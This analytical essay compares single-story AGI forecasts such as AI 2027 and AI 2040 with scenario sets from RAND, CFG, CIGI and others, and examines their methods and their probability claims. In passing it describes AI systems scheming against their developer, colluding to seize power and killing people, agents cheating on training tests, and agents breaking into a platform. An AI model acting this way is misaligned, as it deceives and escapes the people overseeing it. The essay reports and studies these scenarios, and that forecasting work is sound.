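# One detailed AGI scenario or several: how the two kinds of forecast compare

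## What are the two ways of writing scenarios about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Governments, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have tried to work out what its arrival would bring, often by writing scenarios, which are narrative accounts of how events might unfold. Some authors write one detailed story with dates and present it as their best guess. Others write several contrasting stories without predicting which, if any, will come true.

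*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known single story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superhuman AI. It gives figures for many of the steps, such as the 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations used to train OpenBrain's model Agent-1, about 200 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. The authors say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they chose to be concrete and quantitative even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures.

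Three months later RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which takes the other approach and describes eight futures. In "Cold War 2" the United States and China build roughly equal AGI and neither gains a clear advantage. In "The Corked Bottle" development halts before anyone completes AGI. The RAND team chose the eight for the size of their impact rather than their probability, and write that they are "not meant to be predictions about where the world is headed". They cite *AI 2027* among the detailed scenarios that others had already published, and say they aim to show the broad scope of what experts think may occur.

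A *single-trajectory scenario* is one account of how events will go, with dates and causal links between events, offered as a best guess. It may include alternative endings. A *scenario set* is several contrasting futures presented together, usually with no claim about which is most likely. A *vignette* is a short story that illustrates one of the futures in a set.

### Where scenario sets come from

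Writing a set of scenarios is a much older practice than writing a single detailed one. Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND in the early Cold War, developed scenarios as a way of thinking about nuclear strategy, where planners had almost no history to learn from. Scoblic (2020), in *Learning from the Future*, interprets Kahn's work through the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler with fair dice faces risk, because the odds are known. For Scoblic, a situation is uncertain when no comparable case exists. No one could estimate the odds of a war between two nuclear powers by counting earlier ones. Kahn used imagined futures to give planners "ersatz experience", a substitute for the history they lacked.

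Analysts now use the term *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. The arrival of AGI is an obvious candidate, since there are no past cases from which to estimate probabilities. Pavel and colleagues place their method within RAND's work on decisions under deep uncertainty, so their refusal to predict has a theoretical basis.

Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. According to Polytechnique Insights, planners at the oil company Shell drew on the institute's expertise from 1967 for their first long-term studies of alternative futures. One of those planners, Pierre Wack, later gave his own account. Shell's planning system at the time covered six years and assumed "more of the same". Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are right often enough that managers come to rely on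 them, yet they fail at the turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was for growth of 2.1 percent in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent. Oil demand in 1984 fell far outside the range that one major oil company had forecast in 1978. These examples show forecasts failing, but they do not by themselves show that scenarios do better.

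Shell's first attempts did not go well. Wack's team in France built four scenarios from two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would liberalise the oil market. These led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top management could not see what to do with a later set of four, which described a surprise-free future, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, a decade of low growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power.

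Wack concluded that planners had to separate what was still uncertain from what events had already settled. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges also knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week later. His team applied this thinking to oil and looked at Iran, whose reserves would fall relative to its production in every scenario they had drawn up. They inferred that Iran would stop trying to expand output and would push for higher prices. Shell recommended scenario planning throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. According to the introduction to Wack's article, scenario planning had prepared managers for such a crisis, though not for its timing.

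A good deal of prediction went into Shell's scenarios. Before adopting them, Shell had concluded from its studies that the oil market would turn in the sellers' favour, and the Iranian inference was also a prediction. Wack's team left open which of several futures would follow from the things they were fairly sure of. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review says that Shell-style scenario planning has never really been about predicting the future, but that is true only of the choice between scenarios.

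Today's policy institutes work in the same tradition, and their sets of scenarios contain a similar mixture. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers the British civil service five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. (RAND's definition of AGI is less demanding, requiring only that AI be able to do the tasks.) The office calls the scenarios tools rather than predictions and treats estimates of their likelihood as outside its scope. It also defines deep uncertainty more strictly than usual, as a situation in which even the range of possibilities is unknown and no amount of data or calculation will resolve the matter. Yet one of its key findings, stated without qualification, is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. In Canada, the main finding of the workshop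 behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### Where the single dated story comes from

The single-trajectory form, as AI forecasters now practise it, goes back to *What 2026 looks like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He worked in this order because real events unfold forwards, whereas most stories, he observed, are written backwards from an ending chosen in advance to prove a point.

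Kokotajlo was also answering a complaint that most serious discussion of AI's future was abstract, about growth rates or whether one developer or many would lead, and that even the more vivid accounts seldom gave dates. He quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to describe the world in each year until an intelligence explosion, including the size of the world economy. Shlegeris said the only consistent path he could produce was a ridiculously fast one.

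Kokotajlo expected events to depart from his story quickly. He asked anyone who later held this against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable way to compare detailed stories, but it doesn't show whether a less detailed forecast, such as a few dates with probabilities attached, would have served a reader in 2021 better. Kokotajlo has since graded the essay himself, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

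The next influential text, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), was more argument than story. He extended existing trends to conclude that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power behind leading models was roughly tripling each year and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together these amounted to about a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years, not counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents. A jump of similar size had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, which he compared to a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and he expected another by 2027. He predicted that AGIs working as researchers would then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that the American government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

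Aschenbrenner's wording becomes more confident as his scenario proceeds. He calls AGI by 2027 "plausible", but writes that "we'll get" the government project that depends on it. He doesn't give a probability for the whole sequence.

*AI 2027* combined the two approaches. Kokotajlo and four co-authors again wrote forwards, one period at a time, and supported the story with separate research on its main questions. They call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They argue that it is still worth attempting, partly because writing out the whole picture exposes connections an author would otherwise miss, and partly because concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right.

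### A few terms from probability

In Axios' *A new science of prediction*, forecasting means treating the future as a collection of discrete events and assigning each a probability. Neither kind of scenario is forecasting in this narrow sense. A story, even one meant to be accurate, has to be broken into such events before anyone can score it, and there are few terms for doing this.

Every scenario of either kind is a long *conjunction*, a claim that several things all happen. A conjunction cannot be more probable than any one of those things. For example, "AGI arrives in 2027 and its developer is American" is at most as likely as "AGI arrives in 2027".

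The *mode* of a distribution is its single most likely value, and the *median* is the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, and the median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50 percent that year. This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

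Kokotajlo and colleagues ran into this confusion with *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The earlier essay, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021), has a related problem in its title. A median requires outcomes that can be put in order, as years can, and whole histories have no such order. The essay describes a path for which its author knew of no equally detailed and clearly more plausible alternative, which is closer to a mode.

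*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated at 70 percent if it rains on seven in ten of the days they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but a single story about AGI gives only one ending to check.

The *Brier score* measures the error in a forecast by adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70 percent rain and 30 percent dry scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent for each scores 0.5 either way.

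### Works that fall between the two forms

Several well-known works fall between the two forms. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The authors finished the race ending first, then went back to a *branch point*, where the story divides, and wrote a more hopeful continuation from roughly the same premises.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is a set of five scenarios, but each is a long, dated story with two endings. One of them, "Plateau", starts in mid-2025 and follows a leading company that stakes its strategy on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model openly, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of automated hacking. Someone who read only one of these stories would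 have trouble telling it from a single-trajectory scenario. In its account of the method, CFG describes the set as "not predictive", but it also names *What 2026 looks like* as an inspiration and reports informal exchanges with the *AI 2027* team.

A single story need not be a prediction either. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, which gives one detailed account of the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation. The number of stories in a work therefore doesn't determine whether its authors claim to be predicting, though the two are usually related.

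Five questions help compare the two forms. The first is how probable a scenario can be, since every event an author adds makes the whole less likely to come true. The second is how the added detail affects readers, who may find a story more convincing as it becomes less probable. The third is whether any explicit numbers describe a date, an event or the entire story. The fourth is whether the scenario can be checked. A prediction for a given month can fail in that month, while a set of eight futures that nobody called predictions may be hard to prove wrong. The fifth is whether the scenario is useful, which it may not be even if it does well on the other four. For example, the set that left Shell's executives unsure what to do was internally consistent and covered a wide span of possible futures.

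## How was AI 2027 written, and what does it predict?

*AI 2027* is about 50 pages long. Kokotajlo wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They worked forwards to an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, although by the second draft they knew where the first had led.

On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said that at each point he and his co-authors wrote down their best guess at the most likely continuation. This rule doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of ignoring a warning and a 40 percent chance of acting on it. If it ignores the warning, there are four equally likely outcomes. If it acts, one outcome has a 90 percent chance. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step has the government ignore the warning,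 which leads to a story with a probability of 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percent. The story in which the government acts and the usual outcome follows has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent. Starting over gives authors a chance to catch some of these mistakes.

### Exercises, supplements and a rewrite

The team drew many of its ideas from tabletop exercises, in which a group acts out how events might unfold. A session lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit about 25 of these exercises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives two other counts, "more than a dozen" and over 30, perhaps because the team kept running them.

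The game begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it is the last point in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Up to then, the story rests on only a few political assumptions, such as that no government will intervene in a major way before someone automates AI engineering, and that no AI company's security will be good enough to stop China. After that, governments start to consider extreme moves and the sessions diverge. Most sessions end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. Some include an invasion of Taiwan or governments ceding power to the leading company, and a few escalate to a third world war.

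The exercises are therefore mostly relevant to the part of the story the authors trust least. They are also fairly weak evidence, since they show what a dozen people find believable, and real governments may act differently.

The team wrote research supplements on the technical side of the scenario. The two that matter most to the schedule cover when AI will be able to take over programming (timelines) and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence (takeoff). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts on both questions and on AI companies' revenue. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research.

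Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, then volunteered to rewrite the text in a more engaging style. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, takes no credit for the forecast. A passage may be vivid because he wrote it well, so its vividness doesn't show how sure the forecasters were.

### The plot

In AI 2027, the leading AI company is OpenBrain, which the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. It is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses its model Agent-1 to speed up its research. China steals the next model, Agent-2, early in 2027. Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer, and by autumn Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person.

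OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing the lead over China. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own aims, people hand over more and more control, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, OpenBrain builds models whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of humans stays in charge. Alexander, summarizing the case where alignment succeeds, says power passes by default to a few dozen technology executives and American officials, an arrangement he calls "technofeudalism".

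### What kinds of claim does it make?

AI 2027 gives some of its predictions as numbers for specific dates. These include the figure for Agent-1's training, the price of the best AI agents in 2025 (hundreds of dollars a month), and statistics beside the text that change as the reader scrolls through the months. Anyone can compare these with reality once the date has passed, though this takes some judgement because OpenBrain is fictional and a grader has to decide which real company's figures to use.

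AI 2027 also made descriptive claims. It predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use. Coding agents would begin to act more like employees, taking instructions over Slack and making substantial changes on their own. Fair-minded people could easily disagree about whether these predictions came true on time.

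The causal claims matter most to the argument. In the story, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Rivalry between the United States and China leads both to cut corners on safety. These claims could be wrong even if every date turned out right. For example, AI might improve on the story's schedule because companies bought more chips, with automated research adding little. The story could also be right about the mechanism but have dates that are several years too early.

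Other details are only illustrative, and nobody would bet on them. In AI 2027, an advertisement for a 2025 AI assistant suggests asking it to order a burrito through DoorDash, a delivery service, to show what "personal assistant" might mean in practice. Whether such an advertisement ever appeared would tell us nothing about the forecast. The scenario mixes all four kinds of claim, often within a paragraph, and readers have to separate them.

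By publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028, later than the year in the title, and his co-authors expected things to go more slowly. Alexander suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind. He adds that the team kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change.

### The two endings

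The authors reached the race ending by following their rule. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful course, and it took them several attempts. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. In his reading, the authors made things turn out well to show that success was possible in theory.

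One ending is what the authors thought would happen next, and the other came from a search for something better that was still believable. The two endings are therefore not a sample of possible futures, and there is no reason to assume that each has an even chance. They also don't cover the full range of what could happen. The exercises produced outcomes that appear in neither, and David Abecassis, an early adviser on the project, wrote another branch.

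### Why write a forecast as a story?

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often vague. A forecast of what a company will build and when is much easier to dispute than a claim that AI will transform the economy. To encourage such disputes, the team offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They also invited sceptics to bet against them, and soon confirmed two bets. The scenario's dates have also let the team check its own work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that real progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

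The team's other main reason is that writing out the whole picture reveals connections between its parts, which their work on their next scenario, *AI 2040*, best illustrates. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) reports that the team often wrote up ideas it liked, found that they conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two. This is the team's own account, but it is plausible, because a story that includes both chip exports and unemployment in 2032 has to make them consistent, while separate papers on the two subjects don't have to agree.

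But consistency rules out only some stories, while many others remain possible. The race and slowdown endings, for example, start from roughly the same place, and both are meant to be coherent.

Alexander also hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Drawing out specific objections fits well with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. But making a timeline feel plausible is persuasion, which a story can achieve without being accurate.

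Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom the project thanks for reviewing the text, calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. Kokotajlo's answer, in the Lawfare interview, is that each step was the team's best guess at what would come next, not something made up just to be interesting. That is a good answer to the charge that the team chose events for their drama, but it doesn't show whether the guesses were any good. That depends on the research behind them and on what has happened since.

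### AI 2040: a plan written as a story

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the recommendation that the team published in July 2026, has the same year-by-year form as *AI 2027*. It is 90 pages long, and Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). In the story, the United States proposes a deal in 2029, China accepts, and each country inspects the other's data centres. AI development pauses in 2035, when the best systems match top human experts in every field, and the move to superintelligence begins only in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

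The scenario's website, as Hamamoto quotes it, calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors recommend that governments adopt the plan, but they also predict what would follow if governments did. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. The president's offer to China is therefore an assumption, while the team thinks China's acceptance could plausibly happen. The team uses its economic model to predict economic growth of about 50 percent in 2032 if the deal exists.

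A few things in the story are neither recommended nor predicted. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon after the handover of power to AIs in 2040 only "for narrative flow". If the AIs of 2040 said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them that long.

Most of the predictions in *AI 2040* can be tested only if something like the deal takes place, and the authors don't expect it to. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent, and the chance of a race at close to full speed at between 25 and 50 percent. Kokotajlo has since raised his figure for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with him, give the authors' range as 5 to 20 percent, but that range covers Plan A "or something like it".

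The early chapters don't depend on the deal, so they will be easier to check. In the scenario's 2028, for instance, AI is the biggest issue in the American election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. Kokotajlo says the team isn't confident about the election.

Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objects that stories like this blend description, prediction and recommendation, and that so much detail can create a false sense of coherence. The team concedes the point about blending and wishes it had done better, but regards the problem as inherent in the form. It published a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to separate the different kinds of statement. Richard Ngo, who gave criticism while the team was writing, also found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism, according to Mowshowitz.

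One of Kokotajlo's regrets shows how hard it is to separate the story's advice from its forecast. In the story, nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious regulation within the United States should come first, and that it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. Changing the plot to reflect this would alter both the advice and the forecast.

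Kokotajlo defends the format as "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a plan would go to find where it would fail. He models it on military war games. In one held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the American side placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the attacking force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did. The example supports testing a plan against an opponent more than writing a story about it, and Kokotajlo describes war games as the step beyond scenarios.

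*AI 2040* also moves partway towards a set of scenarios. Its default date, 2030, is later than the one in *AI 2027* because the team wanted its stories to cover more of its uncertainty about timing. That date was Larsen's median, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner. *AI 2040* also sketches four other policies, from racing ahead to shutting down frontier development. The AI Futures Project called these "mini-scenarios" in a comment. They are less detailed than the main story and end without a definite outcome.

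## How do security institutes build a set of AGI scenarios?

Institutes that write scenario sets usually begin by listing open questions about the future. They then combine possible answers and write a story for some of the combinations, so their choice of questions largely determines which futures the set can include. Kokotajlo and his co-authors instead began *AI 2027* in the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next.

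### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues started with a literature review, searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI". They found the subject "highly undertheorized" and added statements by companies, journalists and technologists to the review. They drafted some scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers.

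The five drafts were about whether people would manage to govern AGI. They succeed in two. In "The New Renaissance", AGI development continues under strict controls, and in an early version of "The Corked Bottle" it stops because the risks seem too great. In the other three, governance fails and power passes to AGI itself, to one country or alliance, or to nonstate actors in a "neo-medieval" world. The interviewers asked which outcome was most likely, which was preferable and what else policymakers should consider. Pavel and colleagues published these questions but no tally of the answers about likelihood.

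The interviewees repeatedly raised centralisation, meaning how few actors would be able to build AGI. They also disliked reducing the outcome to the United States winning or losing. The team therefore built its final set around two new questions. The first is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is whether AGI makes the United States more powerful, makes its adversaries more powerful, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Combining the two answers to the first question with the four answers to the second gives eight scenarios.

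| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "The Wild Frontier", AGI spreads to so many companies and nonstate groups that governments cannot cope. In "The New '90s", the American government directs AGI development, and foreign rivals are more than a year behind. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China exports AI surveillance and replaces low-skilled workers with robots, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems coordinate and take over much of global policy. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears falling permanently behind and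 considers using force against Taiwan.

Some of these stories fit their cells only loosely. "Cold War 2" is in the column for futures that empower America's adversaries, yet it ends in rough parity. The team had considered a separate outcome in which both sides gain on the rest of the world, but covered it within the first two columns. The halt in "The Corked Bottle" is a treaty that the United States and China both evade while they keep funding AGI. The vignette for "Mushroom Cloud Computing" explains why China might act but never reaches a halt. Authors who use a grid have to fill every cell, even if they have no convincing story for it.

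### Taking a vignette apart

Each of RAND's vignettes is a few paragraphs long and is followed by a discussion of its key assumptions. This format draws on *assumption-based planning*, a method James Dewar and colleagues set out at RAND in 1993. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and ask which of them could fail. They also choose *signposts*, observable events that would show whether an assumption is holding. For example, a plan to reinforce an ally by sea may assume that a certain port will be open. An election win by a party that wants to close the port would be a signpost that the planners may need another plan.

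"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" shows how RAND applies the method. In it, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so the military balance holds. American firms, universities and defence organisations adopt it quickly. The United States and its allies restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips, American and European regulators agree on a common approach, and America's technological lead grows. Pavel and colleagues start with this scenario because it is what many policymakers and technologists hope will happen.

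They then list what would have to be true. The United States must keep its lead in AI research and talent, which would probably take sustained investment and policies that attract skilled people from abroad. Private companies lead American AI development, so the investment depends on commercial returns. If AGI proved unprofitable, the government would have to step in. Allies must also cooperate, since the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain and cannot keep chips from China on its own.

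Developers must also be able to control AGI. Pavel and colleagues point out that this assumption is independent of the others, and that researchers still disagree about whether and how developers can do this. The United States could therefore get its economic and foreign policy right and still face disaster.

The authors are unsure whether a technical lead would be worth having. A country that copied American advances quickly might enjoy most of the benefits, or a shortage of chips might stop it from catching up. The scenario nevertheless assumes that the lead matters.

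Several of the other scenarios change one or two of these assumptions. If AGI is cheap and easy to build, chip controls fail and the result is "The Wild Frontier". If AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, the American government has a reason to take direct control, as it does in "The New '90s". If developers cannot control AGI, the result may be "The AGI Coup".

RAND's lists of assumptions are more useful than its vignettes to a reader who wants to disagree with it. Someone who accepts that America will keep its technical lead but doubts that its allies will cooperate can immediately see which scenario that doubt weakens. A reader of *AI 2027* has to find such assumptions in the plot or the research supplements.

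RAND could have taken the method further. Pavel and colleagues say they used it to identify signposts, but they don't list events to watch for, with dates or thresholds. Without such a list, cooperation between allies, for instance, could weaken a great deal before everyone agreed that the assumption that allies would cooperate had failed.

The vignettes also explain much less than a long story does about how one event leads to another. The discussion of "The AGI Coup" explicitly does not try to identify how such a coup might happen. A footnote refers readers to *AI 2027* for a more detailed example of AI systems colluding.

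### What RAND's grid leaves out

Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, so they do not claim to cover every possibility. They acknowledge that, because they mostly interviewed AI experts, they may have given technical factors too much weight and missed anything those experts overlooked. They defend considering strange futures by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". His warning is a good reason not to dismiss a future for being strange, but it doesn't help anyone choose which of the many strange futures to consider.

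The grid's two axes also affect each other. Export controls on chips, a geopolitical decision, help determine how many actors can build AGI. Cheaper training would make it harder for any one country to dominate. Some of the eight cells may therefore be much less likely than others, although the grid shows them all at the same size.

Every scenario assumes that AGI is possible and would be transformative. Even in the "halt" column, a treaty or the threat of war blocks AGI. The grid omits futures in which researchers try and fail to build AGI, or build it and the balance of power hardly changes.

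The outcome axis also reflects the United States' point of view. A future in which India gained the most from AGI, at the expense of both the United States and China, would have to go in the same column as "The AGI Coup".

### The Centre for Future Generations: 512 combinations

CFG wanted to include more than two variables, so it used *morphological analysis*. In this method, authors choose several variables, list the possible values of each, generate all the combinations and discard the inconsistent or implausible ones.

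The team started with 25 variables and kept nine. It dropped those that matter mainly through their effect on other variables, such as a public backlash, which would make a treaty more likely. It also dropped those that largely follow from others, such as job losses. Each remaining variable is a yes-or-no question, often with a numerical threshold. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. A safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding framework, including the United States, the European Union and China. Other questions cover whether developers can align very capable systems and whether one developer is a year ahead of its competitors. These definitions are much more precise than RAND's two axes.

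Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. To reduce the number, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. For example, CFG ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought AI would be unlikely to become such a high national security priority without that automation.

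CFG describes four exclusions of this kind. Applying all four strictly would still have left 210 combinations. The team narrowed the combinations to about ten storylines by grouping similar ones and judging which groups mattered most for policy. The method makes authors consider combinations they might otherwise miss, but it leaves much of the selection to their judgement.

One of the exclusions removes more than CFG seems to have intended. It rules out worlds in which a front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the American lead over China is less than a year. CFG assumed that both could not be true without an international agreement. They do contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead, the United States would have no lead and both conditions would hold, so the rule also excludes that future. RAND gives Chinese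 dominance its own scenario.

CFG also left out futures in which powerful *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and alter, are available but not misused on a large scale. It says it excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The set is therefore not evidence that releasing powerful models usually ends badly.

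CFG then asked 20 outside experts for comments. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested a long standoff, so the arms race scenario now has an ending for each. CFG also changed an ending of its fastest scenario after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models. The five published scenarios are "Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off".

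"Plateau" covers the possibility that AGI never arrives, which RAND's grid excludes. CFG lists its assumptions before the story begins: developers run out of high-quality data, agents cheat on the tests used to train them, businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors lose enthusiasm. A government could use this scenario to check whether its plans would still make sense without AGI.

CFG decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios, but it did attach some numbers to them. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 in "Take-off". The team based its upper limits partly on estimates from the *AI 2027* project. It also projected scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills developed by the evaluation organisation METR. The "Take-off" score for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same as the median forecast at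 the time on the prediction website Metaculus. On this measure, CFG's fastest scenario started at the level forecasters expected, and its gradual scenarios started lower. The range was not centred on expert or crowd opinion, so a reader who took the middle scenario as a best guess would have been too cautious.

### A day with Canadian security officials

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, came out of a smaller exercise, a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They had received the scenarios beforehand in a background paper, so their job was to discuss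 them rather than create them.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three variables. AI capabilities could follow any of five paths to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to reliably control the resulting systems. There could be many leading developers, two, or one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations (5 × 2 × 3).

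In "AI Stall", AI barely improves but its use spreads. In "Precarious Precipice", AI falls short of AGI but still transforms the economy, and nobody knows whether a sudden leap is coming. The other three scenarios involve *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Two or more actors control it in "Hypercompetition", one actor does in "Hyperpower", and nobody does in "Rogue ASI".

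The authors preferred extreme cases because they are more challenging and people tend to neglect them. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too high for governments to ignore. They left AGI itself out of the set because they think that once it exists, developers could run many copies at high speed and would reach superintelligence almost immediately.

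This differs greatly from RAND's set, where several scenarios, such as "Cold War 2", depict countries living with AGI for some time. If Cass-Beggs and da Mota are right, such a world would end before most governments had adjusted to it. If they are wrong, Canadian officials have no scenarios in their set between advanced AI and superintelligence. Neither group tests this assumption by comparing a scenario of each kind.

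Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt three of their own five scenarios. They call a five-year stall "highly unrealistic" and, at least on current trends, say the same of reliable human control of superintelligence, which two of the scenarios assume. They included "AI Stall" to mark the lower limit of what could happen, and the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that. These are sensible reasons to include a scenario, but they don't make it likely, so a reader shouldn't treat the scenarios in a set as equally likely. These judgements also amount to a rough forecast, which someone who saw only the names of the five scenarios would miss.

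### Sets published in 2026

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Its four scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI in 2030 can do many digital tasks that would take a professional a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues concluded that the evidence available by October 2025 was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assigned no probabilities.

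The institutes describe each scenario by scoring AI from 1 to 5 in areas such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Because progress may be uneven, they add variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". Scenarios that differ only in what AI can do are easy to compare with new evidence, since each new system gives some indication of which path AI is on. But they cannot distinguish a world where one company owns the best AI from one where everyone has it.

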